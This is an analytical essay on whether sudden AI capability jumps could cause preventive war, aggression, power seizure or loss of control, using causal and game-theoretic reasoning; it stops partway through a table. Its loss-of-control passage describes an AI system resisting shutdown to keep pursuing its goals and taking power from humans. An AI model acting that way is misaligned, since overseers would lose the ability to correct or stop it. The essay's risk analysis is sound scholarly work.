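# Capability jumps between AI developers as triggers of conflict or takeover: what would make them necessary or sufficient

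## What is a capability jump, and what is it said to cause?

A capability jump is a rise in what one actor's best AI systems can do that is well above the earlier trend. Within months or less, it opens or widens the actor's lead over rivals. The actor may be a company, such as OpenAI or Google, or a state, such as the United States or China. Since 2014, philosophers, AI researchers and defence analysts have argued that a large enough jump could start a war between great powers, let a few people seize power, or leave humans with AI systems they cannot control. These arguments all start with a jump but then rely on different steps, so evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

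Much of the writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them at nearly all of it. Definitions of AGI vary. Most contributors to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, mean a system that does a general range of important tasks at or above human level with some autonomy. In his chapter, Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation also requires that AGI be able to improve itself, so a country that reaches AGI in his sense already has a means of making the next jump. Such self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress speeds up rapidly. It may be impossible to tell when AI has reached AGI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "potentially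 unknowable", and according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a few people think we have already passed it.

### Level, gap and jump

An actor's capability level is what its best systems can do at a given time. The capability gap, or lead, is the difference between two actors' levels at that time, and analysts often express it as the number of months the follower needs to catch up. The size of a gap is separate from how suddenly it opened. Suppose that for three years a developer called Beta has matched each of Alpha's systems two months after its release. Then Alpha finds a better training method, and Beta needs five months to match the next system. This is a jump, even though the resulting gap is only five months. Suppose two other developers, Gamma and Delta, start level, but Delta works slightly more slowly and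 falls another three months behind each year. After six years the gap is a year and a half, more than three times as large as Beta's, but there has been no jump.

The same lead in months can mean a small or large difference in capability, depending on how fast AI is progressing. If Beta trails Alpha by four months, the gap between them is whatever progress Alpha makes in four months. If Alpha's progress speeds up tenfold, the lag can stay at four months while the gap grows to forty months of progress at the old pace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, relies on this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it.

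A power shift is a change in how a war or a bargain between two states would turn out. A capability gap causes one only if somebody puts the better AI to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in an interview with OpenAI staff for Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), *AI and International Security*, that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

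### Jumps that happened, jumps that people expect, and jumps that people imagine

Some jumps in performance are documented. In autumn 2024 developers announced a way for models to use more computing time to reason before answering, and Pruet and colleagues report an immediate jump on many difficult problems. This does not establish how large a lead such an advance gives its owner, or how long the lead lasts, since rivals may copy it.

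An expected jump is one that a rival seems to be on course for but has not yet made. This is the relevant case for some of the outcomes below, because a government that wants to prevent a jump has to act before it happens. Expectations can be wrong. Mueller writes of attacks on a rival's "real or imagined progress", and thinks that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how close it really is. Jim Mitre, also of RAND, made much the same point to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), saying that the threshold for action depends on rivals' intentions and on perceived as well as actual capabilities.

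There are good reasons to expect mistakes in assessing AI capabilities. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Reasoning models have made assessment harder, because a model that fails a task with little computing power may succeed with more. Sarah Kreps concludes that the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, considers speed itself the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners.

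A government can go to war over a capability jump that never took place, but an AI system can escape its operators only if it actually has the ability to. A false belief can contribute to an escape at most by hurrying developers into building something dangerous without enough care.

### Whose lead over whom?

When one American company leads another, the balance of power between the United States and China changes little. (Mueller mentions in a footnote that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals.) A lead of American companies over Chinese ones looks like a lead between states, but only while the American companies keep their secrets. Aschenbrenner expects that, without much better security, China could steal the key algorithms or the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The gap would then close overnight, without any discoveries by Chinese laboratories.

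The gap in AI capability between a company and its own government deserves more attention. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a leading laboratory announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The government would have to respond to a capability it had not built, which Mitre names as one of the difficulties. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and wield an AGI belonging to an American company, in which case they would have less reason to fear it.

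### Four outcomes

A preventive attack uses force now to avoid an expected loss of power later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an assault that seems imminent. In this scenario, a government sees a rival approaching a jump and expects to be at its mercy afterwards. The rival may promise restraint, but it will soon be strong enough to break that promise, so the government decides that bombing or hacking the rival's data centres today is better than submitting later. Mueller notes that a state that is already ahead may use the same means to keep its lead.

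Aggression by the leading state starts after the jump. The leader uses its better AI to build better weapons, concludes that it can now win with few losses what it could not have won before, and attacks or threatens to. Mitre's example is a cyberweapon so good at finding holes in an enemy's defences that a single strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. For this to end in war, the weapon has to exist, and the leader has to trust it enough to risk an attack and have a goal that it thinks justifies the risk.

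People who use AI to seize power at home need a lead over their compatriots, and there may be no foreign rival involved. A ruler, faction or company that controls systems able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials no longer needs the people whose refusal to obey has stopped coups and toppled dictators in the past. Aschenbrenner says this could lead to robotic forces controlled by one person, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection. He says much more about how a dictator would use these to keep power than about how anyone would take it.

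In a loss-of-control scenario, power passes to the AI systems themselves. A sudden jump makes a system more capable than it was when its developers tested it and could still correct it. If its goals differ from what they intended, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because being off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. The relevant capability gap is between the system and the humans who are supposed to supervise it.

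A gap between developers affects the risk of losing control of AI only indirectly. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety and would race ahead, whereas a country with a two-year lead could spend some of that time making its systems trustworthy. If he is right, a large lead lowers the risk of losing control, but it might also tempt its owner to aggression or frighten a rival into a preventive attack. "A jump causes conflict" and "a jump causes loss of control" are therefore separate claims, and an event that supported one could count against the other.

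*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) connects conflict and takeover. It argues that a state which builds a very capable AI threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Either prospect could lead the rivals to resort to sabotage, and the paper proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought AI might well move quickly from human level to superintelligence. A single project could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. In a public lecture, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) complained that Bostrom was sounding the alarm without any detailed diagnosis of AI's methods and successes.

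In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also suggested that if AI research capacity suddenly became more valuable than almost anything else, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. He thought this was not too likely, and that clear communication could make it less likely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that gradual progress could also produce a decisive advantage.

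Aschenbrenner recast a philosopher's scenario as a contest between the United States and China. He wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a lead of months might be enough if progress were explosive. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on this thesis, so he had a financial stake in being right.

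Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance itself and leave rivals subject to the monopolist's will. The distinction is useful because a capability jump could be large enough to give a state subnuclear dominance but far too small to give it a strategic monopoly.

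Jim Mitre and Joel Predd had published their own list at RAND in February 2025, and Mitre took it to the Senate the following month. It names five problems that AGI might pose for national security:

- wonder weapons, which would appear suddenly and give a large advantage to whoever had them first;
- systemic shifts in the balance of power, as militaries adopt AGI at scale;
- nonexperts whom AGI helps to build dangerous weapons;
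- artificial entities, meaning AI that acts on its own and perhaps beyond human control;
- instability during the race itself, while states and companies compete for dominance.

Only the wonder weapon depends on a sudden lead. Systemic shifts favour the state that adopts the technology best, and Mitre notes that adopting it well has historically mattered more in military innovation than being first to a breakthrough. Nonexperts can do harm even when there is no gap between states, and instability can come before any jump. The list does not include a seizure of power by a country's own leaders or companies.

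Most of these writers disagree about whether humans could control a superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion along these lines. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first to build superintelligence will control it and overpower everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" holds that progress will be about as fast but nobody will keep control. Both assume that AI research, once automated, will accelerate itself, so even a small lead will keep growing. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over a great deal of human work without upending military power or civilisation. None of these camps can cite an actual case of superintelligence, and their examples, such as the Gulf War and the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, are analogies.

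### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows. Oxygen is necessary for a kitchen fire but not sufficient, since kitchens always contain oxygen and seldom burn. An unattended pan of oil on a high flame, in ordinary air, will eventually catch fire, so those conditions together are sufficient, but they are not necessary because a faulty toaster can also start a fire. A trigger is the event that sets off the outcome when the other conditions are in place, such as a match dropped on an oily rag.

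Writers on AI seldom say whether they mean that a jump is necessary, sufficient or only a trigger. Aschenbrenner comes closest to claiming sufficiency when he writes that those with superintelligence will wield "complete dominance" over those without it, but dominance need not involve a war. Mitre says only that AGI "might" bring about his five problems. Kokotajlo denies that a sudden jump is necessary for a decisive lead. Mueller denies that the race for AGI is sufficient for war, because it would have to give some leader a motive to use force and deterrence would then have to fail. A jump could still be a trigger, which is a more modest claim than necessity or sufficiency and depends on what other conditions are already in place.

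## What would show that a jump is necessary or sufficient?

Imagine a historian some decades from now with a list of tense rivalries between states. For each one she notes whether one side's AI jumped ahead of the other's and whether war broke out within the next two years. Every rivalry then falls into one of four cells:

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Fits both claims | Refutes "a jump is sufficient for war" |
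| No jump | Refutes "a jump is necessary for war" | Fits both claims |

In principle, a single case can refute either claim. If a state jumps ahead and peace holds, a jump is not sufficient for war. If two states with equally capable AI go to war, a jump is not necessary. Cases with both a jump and a war, or with neither, cannot prove either claim, however many there are, because the next case may be an exception.

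Taken strictly, the claim that war requires a jump in AI is false, since states fought each other for thousands of years without computers. The claim that a jump always brings war is also weak, because no great-power war followed the jump in reasoning models in autumn 2024, though it is unclear how much of a lead that jump gave anyone. People argue about narrower claims, which concern wars fought over AI or jumps that happen while certain other conditions hold.

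Each outcome needs its own table. No AI system has yet taken lasting power from humans, so the outcome column in the table for loss of control is empty. Past cases can therefore refute the claim that a jump is sufficient for loss of control, but they cannot yet refute the claim that a jump is necessary. For preventive attacks, the rows should separate rivalries by whether leaders expected a jump. Otherwise, if a government bombed its rival's data centres in time to prevent a jump, a historian would record a war without a jump, even though fear of a jump caused it.

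### Why a trigger is usually neither

Much of what we ordinarily call a cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the example of a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The experts know that something else, such as an overturned oil stove, could have set the house on fire. They also know that the short circuit would not have done so without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. They mean that the short circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and that the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the short circuit.

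Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is unnecessary but sufficient for the result. A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Let P be a war between the United States and China, and let A be a jump by one of them. X might then be that the other side notices the jump, expects to lose by waiting, thinks an attack now would work, and doubts that nuclear retaliation would follow. Y covers every other way the war could start, such as a blockade of Taiwan from which neither side backs down.

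A trigger usually has this form, because it works only when the other conditions are in place, and something else could usually have set off the outcome instead. Mackie allowed for exceptions. If every combination of conditions that could lead to war included a jump, the jump would be necessary too.

On Mackie's account, the statement that a jump caused a particular war often contains four claims:

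- a jump is at least an INUS condition of war;
- a jump took place;
- the rest of X was in place;
- no other sufficient set of conditions was present.

Historians are likely to disagree most about the last of these. If a blockade was already bringing the two countries to war, the jump did not cause the war, however alarming it looked.

Sometimes one event contributes to an outcome in two ways. Mackie imagined a cricket team whose injured wicket-keeper can neither bat nor take a vital catch, when either failure is enough to lose the match. The injury was necessary for the defeat even though neither failure was. A jump could be necessary for war in the same way if it frightened the weaker state and emboldened the stronger one, and either reaction was enough to start the war.

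What counts as the cause also depends on which cases one compares. Mackie pointed out that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. It could mean why some people in general fall ill, or why only some do when the virus is present among all of them. He called the group under comparison the causal field. Hostility may explain which pairs of states fight among all pairs, but it cannot explain why only some hostile pairs fight, whereas a jump might. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about a war and still disagree over whether hostility or an AI capability jump caused it, because they are comparing it with different cases.

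A jump that is not followed by conflict or takeover does not refute an INUS claim, because some part of X may have been missing. After every such jump, the claim's defenders can find another condition that did not hold, so the claim is testable only if they list the other conditions beforehand. Karl Mueller's two requirements, that some leader has a motive to use force and that deterrence fails, would be a start, although it is hard to establish before fighting begins that deterrence has failed.

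### How often would it have happened anyway?

Governments rarely work with certainties, so they need definitions of necessity and sufficiency that allow for degrees. The computer scientist Judea Pearl provided them in 1999. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the outcome would have occurred if the cause had been present, given that neither occurred.

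Both are statements about what would have happened, which nobody can observe. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, worked out when ordinary frequencies are enough to calculate them. Let a be the chance of the outcome after a jump and b the chance without one. If nothing else distorts the comparison (no confounding) and a jump never prevents the outcome, then

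PN = (a − b) / a

PS = (a − b) / (1 − b)

In an invented case, war follows 10 percent of jumps and breaks out in 2 percent of rivalries without a jump. Out of a thousand rivalries, 20 would end in war if none had a jump, and 100 would if all of them did. A jump never prevents a war in this case, so the 100 include the original 20, and the other 80 happen only because of the jump. PN is therefore 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. PS is the share of the 980 otherwise peaceful rivalries that a jump would push into war, which is 80 out of 980, or about 8 percent. So jumps can cause most of the wars that follow them even though a jump seldom causes a war.

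PN is useful after a war, when people want to know what to blame. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to the hazard more than doubled the risk, which under the same assumptions means a PN above 50 percent. A government deciding whether it can tolerate a coming jump needs PS, which the 80 percent figure does not measure.

PS can also be higher than PN. Suppose humans lose control of superintelligence in 95 percent of futures with a jump and in 90 percent of futures without one. These figures are invented too, but they roughly fit the view that nobody will keep control, however slowly AI develops. PS is then 50 percent, because a jump would cause humans to lose control in half of the futures where they would otherwise have kept it. PN is only about 5 percent, because nearly all the disasters that followed a jump would have happened without it.

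#### If a jump can also prevent the outcome

The assumption that a jump never prevents the outcome is doubtful for AI, because a state that falls far behind may give way in a dispute it would otherwise have fought over. In the war example, suppose a jump would have averted all 20 wars that were coming anyway. Then it must have caused all 100 wars that follow jumps, and PN is 100 percent. Tian and Pearl's general result gives a range, here 80 to 100 percent for PN and about 8 to 10 percent for PS.

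The assumption of no prevention matters more for loss of control. A large lead might give a developer time for safety work, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, but the jump that created the lead might advance capabilities faster than the developer can test them. Suppose that 10 percent of jumps led to loss of control and so did 10 percent of the periods without a jump. Jumps might have made no difference, or they might have caused every disaster that followed them and averted just as many others. Without the assumption of no prevention, PN could therefore be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

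#### If something else causes both

Confounding means that some third factor affects both the cause and the outcome. Hostile states are more likely to fund a crash programme that produces a jump, and they are also more likely to fight without one. Suppose the rivalries with jumps in the war example were so hostile that 6 percent of them would have ended in war without the jump. Six of every ten wars that followed a jump would then have happened anyway, so PN drops from 80 to 40 percent, even though the observed frequencies are still 10 percent and 2 percent.

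Tian and Pearl use made-up figures for a drug to show how badly this can mislead. In an experiment that assigns the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 patients who take it die, against 14 of every 1,000 who do not, so it looks almost harmless. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die, against 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Here the drug appears to save lives because terminally ill patients avoided it, which made the users look healthy as a group. Together, the two sets of figures imply that every user who died would have lived without the drug, so PN is 100 percent. PS is at most 3.1 percent.

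Tian and Pearl needed both sets of figures to find this out. With only records of what people chose, and no assumption about confounding, they found that PN and PS could each lie anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Nobody can assign capability jumps to states at random. War games can assign them to players, but players risk nothing real. Any figure for PN or PS drawn from history therefore depends on a judgement about which rivalries would have ended in war anyway. The figure may also go out of date. Tian and Pearl warn that such calculations can guide policy only if susceptibility to the cause stays constant, and they doubt that it does in economies under frequent shocks. Relations between nuclear powers in an AI race are unlikely to be more stable than those economies.

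### Clues inside a single case

Frequencies are of little use when there are only a handful of cases, so historians look for evidence within each case, such as minutes, orders, diaries and, for an AI system, its logs. Political scientists call this process tracing. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, explains two of its main tests, which Stephen Van Evera named. In a hoop test, missing evidence seriously weakens a hypothesis, but finding the evidence supports it only a little. For example, a murder suspect who was abroad that day is innocent, but one who was in town may be innocent too. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis, but missing evidence weakens it only a little. A suspect found holding a smoking gun is almost certainly guilty, but most murderers are never seen with one.

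If one state bombed another's data centres, historians might ask whether an expected jump was the reason. That explanation passes a hoop test only if the attacker's leaders believed, before the raid, that a jump was coming, so it fails if they had never heard of the rival's project. An order timing the raid to the week before the rival's new model finished training would be a smoking gun. Governments may keep such orders secret or never write them down, so failing to find one would be only weak evidence against the explanation.

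Both tests are special cases of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability if it is false. In Bennett's example (2014, *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*), the smoking gun has a 20 percent chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true and 5 percent if it is false, a ratio of 4. The table starts from 40 percent confidence in the hypothesis and adds an invented hoop test.

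| Test | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance of the evidence if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gun (Bennett) | 20% | 5% | 73% | 36% |
| Hoop (invented) | 95% | 60% | 51% | 8% |

Bennett earlier wrote that a hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain viable, and that passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to confirm it. He now calls that wording misleading, because documents go missing, measurements go wrong and another explanation may fit better. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) goes further and replaces the named tests with explicit probabilities.

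Passing a hoop test counts for more when the evidence is rare. Mahoney points out that if a condition is always present, the test is trivial. Leaders of nearly any hostile state distrust their rival, so finding that the attacker's leaders did would add almost nothing. Finding that they had moved their own AI researchers into bunkers a week earlier would count for more, because that is much less common. Several clues can add up if they are independent. Two independent smoking-gun documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise confidence from 40 to about 91 percent. If both documents repeat the same informant, the second adds nothing and confidence rises only to 73 percent.

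Mahoney also shows how to test necessity and sufficiency through the steps between a cause and an outcome. This is useful for AI because the test can work before the outcome has ever happened. If a cause is sufficient for an outcome, it must be sufficient for every step that the outcome requires. A preventive attack requires a government to believe that waiting is worse than fighting. If governments expect a rival's jump and remain unworried, they lack this belief, so an expected jump is not sufficient for a preventive attack.

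A jump is not necessary for an outcome if something sufficient for that outcome could arise without one. For example, an AI system that resists human control and can defeat every human check on it would be enough for loss of control. If slow progress shared among all developers could also produce such a system, loss of control does not require a jump. Mahoney warns that such deductions are only as good as the generalisations they start from, and those about superintelligence are disputed.

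### What ten quiet jumps would prove

If the historian found ten jumps and no war after any of them, that would refute the claim that a jump always brings war, but each jump could still carry considerable risk. If the chance of war after each jump were 10 percent, as in the invented example, there would still be about a 35 percent chance of no war after any of the ten.

To see how much risk remains, find the chance of war per jump, p, at which ten quiet cases would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

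(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

At 95 percent confidence, ten quiet jumps are therefore compatible with a chance of war of up to about 26 percent per jump. For samples above thirty in which no patient has suffered a suspected side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends estimating the upper limit as 3 divided by the number of patients. By that rule, it would take 300 quiet jumps to bring the limit down to 1 percent. The great powers will not produce that many jumps, and a 1 percent chance of nuclear war would still be alarming.

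One can also calculate a best guess instead of an upper limit. The textbook chapter *Bayesian Answers* explains how to start with a spread of beliefs about an unknown proportion and adjust it as cases come in. Someone who starts by treating every chance between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, and then sees ten quiet jumps, gets an average estimate of about 8 percent. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values near 0 and 100 percent, and the same ten cases then yield about 4.5 percent. The estimates differ this much because ten cases are too few to outweigh the choice of starting point.

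These calculations treat the jumps as independent and equally dangerous, and both assumptions favour an optimistic conclusion. Ten jumps under the same two cautious presidents are closer to one test than to ten. Small jumps that passed without incident also tell us little about a jump large enough to upset the nuclear balance. The medical guide advises reviewers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. Both questions matter here because a state might hide that its data centre was sabotaged, and a two-month-old jump has had little time to cause anything.

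### Which cases to count

Studying only wars is an easy mistake, and it can make jumps seem to raise the risk of war when they don't. Suppose that nine of ten wars between rivals followed a jump, but 900 of the 1,000 rivalries that stayed peaceful also had one. War then followed 9 of 909 jumps and broke out in 1 of 101 rivalries without a jump, which is about 1 percent in both groups. A list of wars can still refute the claim that a jump is necessary, because one war without a jump is enough, but it cannot show how often jumps pass without a war.

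Peaceful cases can also mislead. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises researchers who select cases where an outcome did not occur to include only those where it could have. War is not a prospect when one Californian company overtakes another. If one of ten jumps between hostile states led to war, the rate is 10 percent. Adding ninety jumps between companies in the same country lowers the overall rate to 1 percent, though the rate for hostile states is still 10 percent.

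The principle is harder to apply when people disagree about whether war is possible. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence makes war over AI impossible might drop every pair of nuclear powers from the sample, which would discard the evidence on whether deterrence works. Gaps in AI capability also vary by degree, with no obvious point at which war becomes possible. *Appendix F*, on negative case selection, had to adapt the principle for a similar reason, because its hypotheses were probabilistic and its causes varied continuously.

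Some conditions are necessary but uninformative. No war over AI could happen without electricity, so by Pearl's definition the PN of electricity for such a war is 100 percent. But electricity doesn't explain why rivals go to war, because peaceful rivals have it too. A jump is just as uninformative if it is defined loosely. Developers release new models so often that, if every release counts as a jump, any future war will come a few weeks after one. Similarly, an AI system must be able to overcome its supervisors before it can escape them, but this is close to a definition of losing control and isn't evidence that a gap between developers is necessary.

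The opposite error is to call an advance a jump only after conflict has followed. If a modest advance is called a breakthrough because it preceded a war, but would have been called an ordinary product launch in a quiet year, then jumps lead to war by definition. The term "decisive strategic advantage" can lead to a similar mistake. It means that a state can impose its will on its rivals, so such an advantage is sufficient for dominance by definition. Evidence is needed to show whether any particular lead, measured in months or in capabilities, would amount to one.

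Before looking at what followed, researchers should decide which measure to use, how far above the trend counts as a jump, and how many months or years to wait for an outcome. They should likewise judge leaders' beliefs from assessments the leaders read at the time, not from memoirs written after the war. It also helps if the people who classify the jumps do not know how each case ended. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, so researchers should try several. If jumps seem to cause war when the cut-off is a lead of seven months, but not when it is six or eight, the finding probably results from the choice of cut-off.

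## When would a state attack over an expected AI lead?

War destroys things that both sides want. Two states that know how a war would probably end could divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between 30 and 70. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such bargains exist under very broad conditions. A capability jump does not remove them. If it raises one side's chance of winning to 80 percent, the stronger side will demand at least 60, but its rival would still rather give up most of the territory than fight.

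Fearon found two main obstacles that could stop rational leaders from reaching such a bargain. The first is private information. Leaders know their own strength and resolve better than their rivals do, and they have reason to exaggerate both. The second is the commitment problem, which arises because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to future restraint. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the political science blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to fighting, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

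Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when an expected shift in power leads to war. A state that is strong now but expects to decline will keep the peace only if it gets at least as much as it could lock in by fighting today. If its rival can't hand over that much at once, the rival has to promise the rest for later. If the shift is large and rapid enough, the rival is certain to want to break that promise afterward.

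### How large a fall leads to war

A simplified version of Powell's argument gives an exact condition. Two states share a prize worth 1 every year, such as influence over a region. If the declining state attacks this year, it wins with probability p, but from next year its chance is only p − d. The winner takes the whole prize for good. War costs the declining state k a year, also for good. The state gives next year δ times the weight of this year, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) to it. Attacking now is therefore worth

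(p − k)/(1 − δ)

If the state waits, the rising state can give it at most the entire prize this year. After that, the rising state has no reason to offer more than its rival could then get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(p − d − k)/(1 − δ)

The state attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting, which simplifies to

d > ((1 − δ)/δ)(1 − p + k)

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.08. Attacking now is worth 3 to the declining state. If its chance of winning drops by 0.30 next year, attacking will then be worth nothing, so the rising state would have to give it 3 this year to prevent a war. The rising state has only 1 to give, so the declining state attacks. If the same drop comes in five yearly steps of 0.06, a transfer of 0.84 is enough in the first year, and the later transfers are smaller. The declining state ends up just as weak, but it never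 gains by attacking.

| Situation | δ | p | k | Smallest fall that leads to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Stronger declining state | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Impatient leaders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Extremely costly war | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.61 |

In the last two cases there is no war, because a state with an even chance of winning has only 0.50 to lose. A more patient state is more likely to attack here, because the benefits of locking in today's strength arrive over many years.

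A cost of 5 a year is a crude stand-in for nuclear war, which would destroy far more than the prize is worth. The formula understates how strongly such costs deter an attack, because it allows a state's income from peace to fall below zero. A state that gives in can normally do no worse than get nothing. If income from peace can't fall below zero, a state in the starting position that expects to lose everything attacks only if k is below 0.4.

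Leaders may fear something worse than getting nothing, such as foreign rule or their own deaths. When k is 5, they would attack only if they expected to lose more than about 5.1 a year by submitting. They would have to regard submission as at least as bad as the nuclear war, unless they thought they could escape retaliation.

### Early enough to see, too fast to bargain over

In these calculations, d is a forecast, and a false forecast can lead to an attack as easily as a true one. But a jump that nobody expects cannot cause a preventive attack. When the weaker state learns of the jump, it has already lost relative power, and attacking from its new position would only add the damage of a war. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a page of teaching notes, explains that once power has shifted, the two states reach a settlement, even if the declining state dislikes the terms.

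The shift therefore has to be visible early enough for the threatened state to strike, but too fast for the rising state to compensate its rival along the way. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy places AI progress in roughly this range. Delaney argues that China might miss a very fast American breakthrough, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. If the transition to superintelligence took months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. An algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise it, though Delaney thinks this unlikely given how steady progress has been.

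### Attacking on a suspicion

Governments seldom know whether a rival's project will succeed. Suppose the state in the starting example thinks the project has a probability q of causing the drop of 0.30, and expects no change otherwise. The expected drop is 0.30q, so the state attacks if q is above about 26 percent. Even if its estimates are accurate, nearly three out of four attacks launched just above that level would hit a project that would not have caused the drop.

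In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro concluded that most large, rapid shifts in power result from decisions to invest in military power, so a rival that sees the investment can deter it by threatening to attack. When both sides have full information, the threat works without being carried out. If a state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to finish the work before its rival can react. The rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence that the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to attack a rival that is not arming.

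Some of this applies to AI. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot detect a better training method. Companies also have commercial reasons to build data centres, so a rival that wanted to deter construction would have to threaten more than the loss of a weapon, because it would be asking a country to give up one of its fastest-growing industries.

### Wars that need no shift

Private information could make even a surprise jump dangerous. Suppose a country announces that its new AI has found a way into its rival's air defences. To prove this, the country would have to reveal the weakness, which the rival could then repair. If the country keeps the weakness secret, the rival may assume the claim is a bluff and refuse to give way. The two sides could then go to war because they disagree about how far power has shifted, even though neither expects it to shift again.

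*The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005), a set of university lecture notes, adds two other causes: indivisible stakes and the costs of peace. A monopoly on superintelligence might look indivisible because sharing it would end it, but states could still agree to joint control, or one could pay the other to give way. The costs of peace might be harder to avoid. Powell noted that a state may compare the cost of deterring an attack year after year with the cost of trying to eliminate the threat. If staying level in AI took a tenth of national income every year, a government might consider a war that ended the race cheaper, even if neither side was pulling ahead.

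Preemptive attacks can occur even between equals. If whichever state uses a cyberweapon first can disable the other, both have a reason to attack first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that Powell treats this as a power shift too, because a state that does not strike lets the advantage pass to its opponent. Two countries with equally good AI could therefore face a large, rapid shift every time they wait, so this kind of war does not require a capability jump.

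None of these conditions guarantees a war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In his view, trying to explain why a particular crisis ended in war is like trying to explain why a coin came up heads. Fearon acknowledged that leaders are sometimes irrational, and an irrational leader can fight even when none of the conditions holds.

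### Who would attack whom?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND apply this theory to AI in a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued. Their framework has four variables, which correspond fairly closely to the bargaining model.

| Variable | In the bargaining model | An example for AI |
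|---|---|---|
| The expected power shift | d, and how soon it comes | Slow military adoption makes the fall gradual |
| Effectiveness of preventive strategies | Complete, since the winner takes everything for good | A trained model survives an attack if copies exist elsewhere |
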